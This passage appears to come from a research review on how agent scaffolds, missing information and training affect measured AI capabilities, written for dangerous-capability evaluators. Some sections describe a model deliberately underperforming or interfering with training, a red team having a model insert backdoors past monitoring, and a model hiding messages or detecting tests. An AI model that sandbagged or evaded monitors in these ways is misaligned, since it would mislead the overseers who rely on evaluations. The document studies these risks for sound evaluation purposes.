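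| Model | Widest gap, Level 1 | Widest gap, Level 2 | Planning scaffolds, Level 1 | Planning scaffolds, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 26.2 | +25.0 | +26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4 | 22.1 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.9 | 27.9 | −2.9 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.7 | 16.7 | −1.3 | −10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 5.8 | −0.6 | −4.3 |

If capabilities are harder to elicit on harder tasks, we'd expect a poor scaffold to lower scores more on Level 2 than on Level 1. The widest gap is larger on Level 2 for all five models. But the increase is tiny for Haiku and GPT-5.5, and Opus is the only model whose confidence intervals for the two levels don't overlap. Starace did not run Level 3, so we can't tell from this study whether the gap is largest on GAIA's hardest questions.

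The widest gap also exaggerates small effects. It can't be negative, so even three equally good scaffolds would show some gap by chance. For GPT-5.5, none of the differences between scaffolds was statistically significant.

A larger problem is that ReAct had different tools. It used a web browser where the other two scaffolds used a search tool, and it had no text editor. The 28-point gap for Opus on Level 2 is between ReAct and planner-actor-rater, so it may come from the tools, the loop or both. Opus's scores differed by only about one point between the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools. Between those two scaffolds, only Gemini's gap grew substantially with difficulty, and the scaffold that was better for Haiku was worse for Gemini. These results only weakly support the idea that scaffolds matter most on hard tasks.

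The figures for the Claude models also exclude 314 runs affected by a software fault that appeared after the scaffold removed earlier web addresses from the context. Counting these runs as failures shrinks the Opus gap on Level 2 from 28 points to 14. Excluding them may overstate the planning scaffolds' scores, because the fault probably affects long, difficult runs most.

Added inference is less likely to explain the gains here than in Rodionov's experiments. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-executor. It also wrote more output tokens than either, yet scored lowest with every model except Haiku.

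Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held on Level 1 but not on Level 2, where Opus had the widest gap between scaffolds. He compares that gap with an older result by Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. Newer models have long since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the result shows that differences of this size are not new.

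### Evidence that the order of models holds

Scaffolds may leave the ranking of models mostly intact even if they shift scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), the largest study on this question, covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. It found that scores are hard to predict for a new scaffold, while rankings remain fairly stable.

To see how both can be true, suppose three agents score 30, 50 and 70, and a method predicts 45, 65 and 85. The method ranks the agents correctly but predicts each score 15 points too high. R², which measures how much of the variation in scores the predictions explain, is only 0.16.

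In Ndzomga's test with unfamiliar scaffolds, the best methods reached an average R² of 0.65 and a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. They ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, and the average across all the methods was still about 87%.

Ndzomga ranked agents, each a combination of a model and a scaffold. He selected some of a benchmark's tasks using results from other scaffolds, then checked whether those tasks ranked the new scaffold's agents in the same order as the full benchmark. He did not compare the same models' ranks across scaffolds. Some agreement is automatic because the selected tasks also count towards the full score. Seven of the eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds.

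Starace's data let us compare the same five models under different scaffolds. On Level 2, eight of the ten pairs of models keep their order between any two scaffolds. Sonnet and Haiku always come fourth and fifth, but GPT-5.5 comes first with ReAct, Opus with planner-actor-rater and Gemini with planner-executor. If the faulty runs count as failures, only Gemini and GPT-5.5 ever change places. Large differences between models therefore seem more likely than small ones to persist when the scaffold changes.

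*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also found, in a smaller test, that models changed rank between scaffolds. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last of three models in another. However, each combination of model and scaffold had only 15 tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests whether commercial coding agents give models a longer time horizon than METR's own general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. It compares Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. METR resampled its results many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests Triframe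 may be better, but the difference is not significant.

Developers had optimised the commercial agents for their own models, so the lack of an advantage is surprising. METR suggests this is partly because the agents are intended for users who check in on them while they work. METR's tests had no user, but GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering the user further help. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the end and submitted a poor solution instead of trying another approach.

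The token limit probably wasn't too low to explain the result, since the preliminary estimate barely changed when METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens. But METR describes its adaptations of both commercial agents as rough and thinks that small changes could make them moderately better. In other preliminary results from METR, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so the best scaffold may depend on the model even when the average difference is small.

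METR's result can be consistent with the very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. METR compared scaffolds that already worked well on long tasks, whereas the Standard harness lacked the memory of earlier reasoning that the games require. Restoring a missing function can change scores much more than replacing one adequate scaffold with another.

### A stable order of models is not a stable order of tasks

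The ordering assumption is about tasks, and changing the scaffold can reverse the order of tasks without changing any model's rank. The numbers in this invented example are percentage scores.

| Scaffold | Model | Repairing spreadsheets | Research on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a browser | A | 80 | 40 |
| Without a browser | B | 60 | 20 |
| With a browser, but poor file tools | A | 50 | 90 |
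| With a browser, but poor file tools | B | 30 | 70 |

Model A beats model B by 20 points everywhere, so the order of models never changes. But spreadsheets are easier than web research in one scaffold and harder in the other. An evaluator who knew only that model rankings carry over between scaffolds could not infer that a model that succeeds at web research will also succeed with spreadsheets.

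Ndzomga's data suggest that real tasks are only loosely ordered. For each benchmark, he calculated the correlation between agents' results on pairs of tasks. The average ranged from 0.03 on a web-navigation benchmark to 0.30 on a command-line one. Even on a perfect Guttman scale, two tasks that 70% and 30% of agents solve would have a correlation of only 0.43. The correlation would be lower for tasks further apart in difficulty, and luck in single runs also reduces it, so the low averages don't rule out an order. But they do mean that success on one task is usually weak evidence about success on another.

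The same study gives some evidence that broad differences in difficulty carry over from one scaffold to another. Ndzomga's best selection rule keeps the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents solved. On the web-navigation benchmark, this rule predicted the ranking of agents in an unfamiliar scaffold with a correlation of 0.91. Random sets of the same size averaged 0.81 across all the study's tests on that benchmark. If the new scaffold had completely changed which tasks were hard, the rule would have predicted less well, because many of the tasks it kept would have become trivial or impossible and would no longer have separated good agents from bad ones.

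Whether Level 1 of GAIA is easier than Level 2 depends on the scaffold. With ReAct, all five models scored higher on Level 1, Opus by 27 points. With planner-actor-rater, Opus scored 81% on Level 1 and 84% on Level 2. These confidence intervals overlap, so the two levels became about equally hard for Opus rather than clearly reversing order.

These orders rank scores. Ranking elicitation difficulty would also require measuring the work that goes into a scaffold, and that work is often uneven. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and less on the others.

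The same change can also help much more on some tasks than on others. Rodionov's stop-and-report instruction raised ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points, but its effect on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. An evaluator who compared the two instructions only on Terminal-Bench would have had little reason to prefer either, and could have chosen the one that scored as much as 7 points lower on ARC-AGI-3.

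## Agents that fail for want of one piece of information

An agent can have good tools and a large token budget and still fail because it lacks a fact the task depends on. Its score stays at or near zero however long it works, which looks just like a capability that is very hard to elicit. Once someone adds the fact to the prompt, the agent may succeed on its first attempt. This problem is different from failing to recall a fact the model has stored, because thinking longer can't retrieve a fact the model never learned.

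### Tasks with a hidden rulebook

In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled fifteen professional tasks for agents, such as auditing airline bookings and scoring the risk in contract clauses. Each task depends on a separate document of a few kilobytes. The documents consist mostly of private conventions that the researchers chose, such as a baseline of 235 rather than 240. No agent could work these out from the instruction or the files. Some documents also contain code for a difficult calculation, which a capable agent could in principle write itself.

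The agent gets the same instruction whether or not it has the document. The instruction refers only to an established in-house specification and tells the agent to follow common conventions if it can't find one. An agent without the document therefore submits a confident answer, which a program can grade, instead of giving up.

To check for leaks, the researchers scanned the instructions and data for the hidden values and for any mention of the document. They had scripts for only nine of the fifteen tasks, and a scan can miss a rule that is worded differently. The results without the document are more reassuring, because any leak was evidently too small to help.

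| Model and scaffold | Passes without the document | Passes with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 0 of 75 | 51 of 75 (68%) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus in OpenCode | Not tested | 17 of 75 (23%) |

Each model had five runs per task. Without the document, Opus failed every run on all fifteen tasks. Adding that short text was enough for it to pass every run on eight tasks and some runs on four, but it still passed none on the other three. An evaluator who saw only the results without the document could not have ranked the tasks by elicitation difficulty.

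The text can be very short. When Tian and colleagues cut the document for a publication-indexing task from 4,379 bytes to 1,078, the length of a long paragraph, Opus still passed all five runs.

### One task from start to finish

In one task, the agent calculates what products cost from a list of their parts, some of which have parts of their own. The document contains four conventions. Overhead is 12% and applies at each level of assembly, not once at the end. A part with no listed price costs 0.00, and if a part contains itself, its cost is entered as −1.00.

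Suppose the product is a lamp (an invented example). It has a base and a head, and the base costs 20. The head has a bulb that costs 4, a shade that costs 6 and a clip with no listed price.

1. The agent reads the list and sees that it must cost the head before the lamp.
2. It enters 0 for the clip, so the parts of the head cost 10.
3. It adds 12%, which makes the head 11.20.
4. It adds the base to get 31.20, then adds 12% again, which makes the lamp 34.944.
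5. It finds a bracket that contains a hinge, which in turn contains the same bracket. It enters −1.00 instead of calculating forever.
6. It writes the results to a file in the required format, and a program compares them with the correct values.

Without the document, an agent might sensibly leave out overhead and answer 30. Even if it guessed the overhead rate of 12% but applied it only once, it would answer 33.60. Suppose there are 20 plausible overhead rates, two ways to apply them, four treatments of a missing price and five of a circular part. An agent that picked one of the 800 combinations at random would pass about once in 800 runs. Longer thinking would not improve its odds, because nothing in the task indicates which combination is right.

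Choosing among 800 combinations takes fewer than 10 bits of information. That is too little to have supplied the rest of the ability, as with the tiny fine-tunes that Donoway and colleagues studied. The model could already read the list, work through the levels and do the arithmetic.

Opus failed this task in all five runs without the document and passed all five with it. Tian and colleagues then gave Opus a document of nearly the same length with three wrong conventions, including an overhead of 15%. Opus failed all five runs again, so the improvement came from the correct values and not from the extra text.

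Qwen failed all five runs even with the correct document. The researchers then put the document and the data into an ordinary conversation, with no files to find and no tools to use. In all ten conversations, Qwen restated the conventions correctly and got the right answer. It did equally well on a shortened version of the contract task, which it had also failed in every run as an agent. Tian and colleagues think it probably had trouble finding files, using tools or formatting its output. So the missing fact was the only obstacle for Opus, while Qwen had another that the document didn't remove.

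### Extra text on tasks the model can already do

Developers now routinely give agents written instructions for particular kinds of work. They call each set a "skill", but "guide" is less confusing, because it is a text the model reads, not an ability it has. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 216,938 guides and tested when they help.

A model attempted ordinary programming and data-processing tasks without guides, with three guides found by keyword search, and with three irrelevant guides of similar length. The comparison of scores included only subject areas where the model could solve at least some tasks unaided.

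They also wrote 260 small tasks with arbitrary rules, such as an invented way of calculating a checksum (a short value used to detect errors in data). For these tasks, they gave the model the one guide that stated the rule. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Ordinary tasks, no guide | Ordinary tasks, guides from search | Ordinary tasks, irrelevant guides | Arbitrary rules, no guide | Arbitrary rules, right guide |
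|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96 | 96 | 96 | 0 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 83 | 84 | 0 | 72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 93 | 91 | 91 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93 | 92 | 93 | 0 | 99 |

On ordinary tasks, the guides from the search helped no more than irrelevant ones. Haiku's drop from 87% to 83% is the only statistically significant change, partly because Haiku attempted about four times as many tasks as the others. Irrelevant text lowered its score almost as much, so the main cause is probably distraction rather than bad advice. But the search looked only at titles and may often have returned guides barely related to the task, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a well-chosen guide would help.

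Three of the four models applied the arbitrary rules they were given almost perfectly. Haiku scored only 72%, and general weakness doesn't seem to explain this, since Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Sha and colleagues class as the weakest of the four, scored 98%. Each model attempted between 43 and 210 of the tasks, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. All four answered in one go without tools, so the experiment shows that they can follow a new rule, but not that they could keep following it through a long agentic task.

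### How often real failures are of this kind

Both sets of tasks are artificial. The researchers built them around rules that nobody could guess, so a score near zero without the rule was almost guaranteed. The results show that a missing fact can look like a missing ability, but they can't show how common this is in practice.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic estimate, using 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each with total payments of at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request, as freelancers often do. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks with no further information, 49% after questioning a simulated client and 75% with the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71% in the same three conditions.

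The full requirements removed about 70% of each model's failures, but Luna still failed 25% of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash 29%. Part of the improvement may have little to do with understanding the client, because the missing details include how the tests will run the software, and a good program written without them could still fail.

Both models did much better when they received all the requirements than when they had to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, where they removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 coding and database tasks. With three attempts per task, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39% when it had to notice what was missing or unclear and ask about it. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. The researchers chose tasks that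 models could solve with the information but almost never without it, so the drop is larger than it would be on typical work.

Noticing that a fact is missing is itself an agentic capability. A test that supplies every fact can show that an agent is able to do the rest of the job, but it will overstate how well the agent performs alone.

Guides also help on realistic tasks, though less than on the artificial ones. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks. Guides chosen by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4% on the seven cybersecurity tasks, and from 0% to 81.5% on one intrusion-detection task.

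Thirteen tasks had lower pass rates with guides, but the largest drop was four passes in 54 runs, so chance could explain much of this. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out a more important limitation: nearly all the evidence for guides comes from tests in which someone had picked the right one for the task. Sha and colleagues' library contained the right guide for 18 questions about details of real research papers, but keyword search did not find it for any of them.

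### Eliciting an ability or providing information

The obvious objection is that none of this is elicitation, because writing information into the prompt that the model never had gives it something new. Greenblatt and colleagues' rule against putting a French dictionary in the prompt seems to exclude such a prompt too.

The objection is right about the information but not about everything the agent does with it. In the costing task, the document provided the 12% rate but not the ability to find the parts list, work through the levels and handle a circular entry, which Opus could show only once it knew the rules. *SkillsBench* similarly allows its guides to contain expertise for a whole class of problems but never the solution to a particular one.

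Sha and colleagues' 18 questions about research papers are different, because each asks for specific values, such as the dose of a reagent, that the right guide states outright. The models scored 0% without that guide and 61% to 78% with it, but this shows little more than that they can find a value in a text.

We can also ask whether a skilled person could do the task from the instruction alone. A cost accountant who had never seen the company's rules would also get the lamp's cost wrong. If the test is meant to measure skill at costing, the 12% rate should be treated as part of the question, and leaving it out is a fault in the test. But a specialist in breaking into networks would be expected to know an obscure technique for doing so, so a model that has to be told the technique lacks something the specialist has.

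If the model can write the guide itself, using it clearly counts as elicitation. In *SkillsBench*, three agents wrote their own guides before doing the tasks. They scored 8 to 12 percentage points lower than with no guides, whereas guides chosen by people raised the same agents' scores by 18 to 25 points. This suggests that the chosen guides contained expertise the agents could not easily produce. The comparison is imperfect, because the agents sometimes never opened the guides they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task.

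An evaluator concerned with misuse may care little whether a capability was elicited from the model or provided to it. She cares what a person with the model could do, and a person who can paste in a page of public instructions gets the higher score either way. Donoway and colleagues suggest that actors with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, while a capability the model has to be taught has a higher information barrier. But if the model only lacks a rule that fits in a kilobyte of text, the barrier is very low, even if the rule is entirely new to the model.

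The evaluator needs to ask who has the missing information. If it is public, the test should supply it or let the model look it up, as in the biology tests of gpt-oss, where the model could browse the web. If only the target has it, as with the layout of a private network, an attacker would have to discover it, so a test that supplied it would skip part of the attack.

The difficult case is expert knowledge that the attacker lacks and hopes to get from the model. If the evaluator supplies it, the test no longer measures whether the model can provide it, but withholding it could hide how much the model would do for someone who already had it. The evaluator can run the test both ways and report both scores, since a novice and an expert would pose different risks with the same model.

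## When success with one capability is evidence about another

An evaluator can't test a model on every dangerous task, partly because some of the tests would be dangerous. She has to test what she can and infer the rest. This inference can be sound only if the capabilities are related in specific ways.

### From a test result to an estimate of risk

Redwood Research divides the inference into four steps. The developer first chooses a *risk metric*, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) that a model inserts into company code each month. The developer then constructs a proxy task, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates from the result to a bound on the risk metric.

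In the essay's example, researchers write programming problems in which an untrusted model tries to insert backdoors despite monitoring. A red team, people playing the attacker, prompts the model to carry out promising attacks. The researchers then use statistics and game theory to conservatively estimate how many backdoors the model might insert in real use.

Three of the four steps usually rely on an order of difficulty.

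| Step | Order assumed |
|---|---|
| Risk metric | None |
| Proxy task | A model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy |
| Elicitation | Effort that brings out one skill also brings out similar ones |
| Extrapolation | The dangerous task is at least as hard to elicit as the proxy |

The proxy assumption is about what a model is able to do, while the extrapolation assumption is about how much effort it takes to elicit an ability. Suppose a quiz tests knowledge that a dangerous task requires. Eliciting good performance takes 400 training examples on the quiz but only five on the dangerous task. An evaluator who trains the model on 50 quiz examples sees a low score and concludes that the model cannot do the dangerous task. An attacker then gets the model to do it with five good demonstrations. The evaluator was wrong because the quiz, although it tested knowledge the task requires,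 needed more training than the task itself.

Some conclusions don't require ranking tasks by difficulty. If the red team works on the dangerous task itself, the developer only has to argue that the team is at least as capable as the likely attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they stand in for. But no team can stand in for everyone who might improve an open-weight model over several years. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the essay suggests repeating the tests as elicitation methods improve.

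### What training can fail to bring out

Evaluators can test a capability in four broad ways, each of which needs its own assumption.

| Kind of evaluation | What the evaluator has to assume |
|---|---|
| Prompting without further training | The model does its best when asked |
| Reinforcement learning | The model sometimes tries a strategy that works |
| Supervised fine-tuning on tasks like those in the test | Training changes the model as the examples require |
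| Inspection of the model's internal workings | Researchers understand those workings well enough, which nobody can yet measure reliably |

A model that deliberately underperformed could violate any of the first three assumptions, especially if it underperformed only on a few important tasks. According to Redwood Research, the researcher Evan Hubinger says the main reason supervised fine-tuning might fail is that the model could deliberately interfere with training. Redwood is more worried about "more boring failures".

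Elicitation can fail because humans may be unable to demonstrate the best strategy. A model might recognise who runs an anonymous Twitter account from the writing style, and use this to persuade another system that it is not in a test. A person writing demonstrations in a hurry is unlikely to think of this. Reinforcement learning can sometimes find strategies that people would not demonstrate. In the arcade game Qbert, for example, an automated search found a bug that made very high scores possible without an expert's skills. But the search may fail if there are too many strategies to try, as when a model could hide a message in a text in thousands of ways.

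Another possible failure involves abilities that a model acquires while it works. Suppose a future model learns by updating an internal memory, and its developer trains it on tasks that last a few days. The model may learn how to learn in general and so could keep learning for a month. The developer never trained this month-long ability directly and may be unable to, because the usual methods for training such networks work poorly on very long sequences. Fine-tuning could then bring out the model's ability to do the shorter, easier tasks but not the month-long ones, even though the model is capable of both.

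Password-locked models can't settle whether this happens, because experimenters can hide only abilities they have already seen.

A third failure comes from having few tasks. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model does badly on one test task, such as secretly cooperating with another AI system, the developer may conclude that it lacks the ability. But the model might have the ability and be held back by an obstacle specific to that task, which training on the first five would not have removed.

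### One scale for models and benchmarks

The broadest statistical case for a common order comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted them to one formula:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, measured on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The formula has no term for a benchmark's subject, so each model has one capability value for mathematics, programming and everything else.

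The formula fits well given how simple it is. On average, it explains 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Epoch AI now uses a version of it for its Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Other analyses of Epoch AI's data also suggest that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single component captures about half the variance in scores, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. Epoch AI also found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It cautions that comparing models released years apart inflates such correlations, since a 2025 model will beat a 2019 one at almost anything. Researchers outside Epoch AI have disagreed about how many factors underlie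 language models' scores. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three and another found only one.

Even a perfect fit would rank the *models* in one order, which is different from ranking the tasks in one order. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
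|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model at 140 should score higher on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score higher on ARC-AGI. Under the formula, which benchmark is easier can therefore depend on the model. The formula rules out only a change in the ranking of models from one benchmark to another, because a more capable model should score higher on every benchmark. This fits the evidence from agent scaffolds, where the ranking of models was more stable than their scores.

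The index also describes scores and doesn't measure elicitation effort. Many of its results come from outside sources that often used different scaffolds for different models. A high correlation between a quiz and an agentic benchmark means that models that do well on one tend to do well on the other, but an evaluator who has fully elicited a model's agentic skill may still not have fully elicited its knowledge.

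Epoch AI considers two explanations for the single scale. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

The difference matters for dangerous capabilities. In a deep world, a model's general score would be good evidence about a dangerous skill that nobody had trained. In a contingent world, such a skill could be much weaker than the general score suggests, and a dangerous skill that a developer had trained for other reasons could be much stronger. Epoch AI sees weak evidence for the contingent world in Claude models, which are strong at agentic work but did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

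### Exceptions to a good average fit

A formula that predicts most scores well can still be badly wrong about the one that matters. Suppose the scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the formula explains 81% of the variation. Its errors have a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the errors are normally distributed, about one model in 20 will miss its predicted score by more than 17 points.

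The fit is also worse among models of similar strength, which are usually the ones an evaluator has to tell apart. If the predicted scores of this year's leading models are only a third as spread out as those of all models, and the prediction errors are the same size, the predictions would explain about 32% of the variation in scores instead of 81%.

An evaluator of dangerous capabilities needs every inference to be right, because one missed capability may be enough to cause harm. Suppose she infers that a model lacks each of 20 dangerous skills, and each inference has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 64%.

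Epoch AI's data contain exceptions of this kind. Ho and colleagues found that the formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the advantage in software engineering persists in recent models, though the mathematics gap may be narrowing. Ho and colleagues write that a single number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

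The general index provides little direct evidence about cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate cyber index. Finding a weakness in a program and writing an exploit for it are also different abilities, and an attacker needs both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* concludes from about fifteen benchmarks that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. An evaluator relying only on the general index would have had almost no cyber scores that could show this advance.

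*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rates each model on four axes, which it labels fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. The four axes predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did. Scientific knowledge and agentic capability came out as separate axes, which is evidence against using one as a proxy for the other.

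Part of the improvement probably comes from including human test-takers, who find abstract puzzles easy and expert science questions hard, while the reverse is true of many models. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the researchers could not identify a single set of axes without adding assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. The result is stronger evidence that one dimension is too few than that four is the right number.

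### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Benchmark correlations leave open whether training on one task brings out performance on another. In 2024, Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured this for questions of different difficulty. They calculated

share of gain recovered = (Easy − None) / (Hard − None)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions, measured without training, after training on easy questions, or after training on hard questions. If accuracy is 40% without training, 52% after training on easy questions and 55% after training on hard ones, then training on easy questions recovers 12 of the 15 points gained by training on hard ones, or 80%.

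The share was usually between 70% and 100% across four sets of questions on science, mathematics and general knowledge. This range held for Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and for several measures of difficulty, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps. The share may have begun to fall when the difference in difficulty was large.

Much of this "training" was eight or ten examples in the prompt. Ten third-grade science questions helped the model almost as much on college questions as ten college questions did. Third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics, so they probably brought out knowledge it already had. That makes the result good evidence that elicitation can spread from easy questions to hard ones.

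Evaluators usually want to infer from a model's success on hard problems that it can also solve easier ones. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) supports this inference, finding that models trained by reinforcement learning on the hardest of five levels also solved simple problems. Models trained on easier levels failed to improve on harder ones. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found almost no difference in either direction. Training on primary-school arithmetic and on very difficult mathematics gave average scores within two points of each other.

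Differences in training method may explain the disagreement. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* used on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model gives feedback on each part of the student's own attempts. The student can learn from that feedback even if it never gets the answer right. A problem's difficulty may therefore matter less than in reinforcement learning, where the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

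Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, challenge the idea that gains from training spread reliably from easy questions to hard ones or from hard to easy. They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question, not by human judgement. They divided each of six datasets into ten levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Gains shrank as the distance between the training and test levels grew, and sometimes a model ended up worse than before training.

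Human ratings had little connection with difficulty for the models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between answer length and model difficulty on one set of mathematics problems. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, longer answers tended to accompany easier questions (correlation −0.28).

If grade level has little relation to how hard questions are for models, a third-grade set and a college set may contain more similar mixes of easy and hard questions for models than their names suggest. Transfer between the sets would then be less surprising. This may explain part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues, but not all of it, because they also used a measure based on models' own performance and found that their models did worse on questions that people find harder.

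Kordi and colleagues also found evidence that an order exists. They tested Qwen3 models, which had not been used to set the difficulty levels, and accuracy fell consistently from the easiest level to the hardest. Within one dataset, a difficulty order learned from earlier models can therefore predict which questions a new model will get wrong. But in the same study, training on one part of that order did not reliably improve accuracy on the rest, so a stable order of scores poorly predicts how far elicitation will spread.

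### Tasks that people can check

An evaluator might avoid relying on an order by training the model directly on each dangerous task. *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* proposes that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can get a model to do any task it is capable of, as long as people can check whether it has done the task and the model isn't wildly superhuman.

In the essay's example, a computer's owner doesn't know how to hack it, so she can't demonstrate the attack. But only someone who had hacked the computer could make a blue banana appear on its screen, so she can recognise success and reward the model whenever the banana appears.

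If "capable" means that a little fine-tuning would get the model to do the task, the hypothesis is true by definition. In a more useful version, the model counts as capable if it would do the task after training on at most 1,000 good demonstrations, even if nobody knows how to write them. The hypothesis then predicts that developers who can only check whether the task was done correctly could also train the model to do it, given a large amount of computation, such as 1% of that used for its initial training.

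That budget is plausible for one capability but not for a thousand. At 1% each, a thousand efforts would add up to ten times the budget of the initial training. If the developer instead split 1% among them, each would get 0.001%. Some attempts would then fail for ordinary reasons, such as a badly chosen learning rate, and the evaluator could not distinguish those failures from a lack of ability. A very large budget has the opposite problem, because it may teach the model something new.

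Eliciting many capabilities would take much less effort if they shared one obstacle. A developer could then make a serious effort on ten randomly chosen capabilities and hope that the improvement spread to the rest. Training the locked model Cedar on almost any task helped with the others, but the gains from training Oak, another locked model, barely spread.

METR sorts model failures into three groups. A failure is *spurious* if a small fix that works on one kind of task should work on nearly all others, as when a model misuses the required output format. It is a *trade-off* if a fix that helps with one kind of task may hurt on another. It is *real* if it has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Success with one capability is good evidence about another if the only obstacle was spurious and the same fix applies to both. METR had not confirmed by experiment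 that failures fall into these groups.

Success is also easier to check on some dangerous tasks than on others. A program can verify that an agent has broken into a test network. But someone would have to carry out a plan for a biological weapon to verify that it works, so an evaluator has to use a proxy and make assumptions about whether the proxy is harder or easier to elicit than the real capability.

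### Knowledge tests as a first screen

A quiz is a natural first test because it costs far less than a long agentic exercise or a human-uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. One developer's policy, quoted earlier, called for fine-tuning and agentic tools only when preliminary evaluations could not rule out a hazardous capability. A quiz score alone is not enough to rule one out.

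| Quiz result | Inference | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model lacks the knowledge | The evaluator removed refusals, allowed thinking and trained the model enough |
| Low | The model cannot do the dangerous task | The inference above holds, the task requires the knowledge, and the model cannot look it up |
| High | The model needs more expensive tests | Nothing more, if the evaluator treats the quiz only as a screen |
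| High | The model can do the dangerous task | The model can also plan, use tools and recover from mistakes |

The second inference is the one that saves money, but it can easily be wrong. GPT-5 could not directly recall about a third of the Wikipedia facts it had stored, and the password-locked models needed a few hundred examples to recover their quiz performance. A model with a browser may not need to have stored the facts at all. Unless an evaluator accounts for each of these possibilities, a low score could lead her to skip the test that would have revealed the danger.

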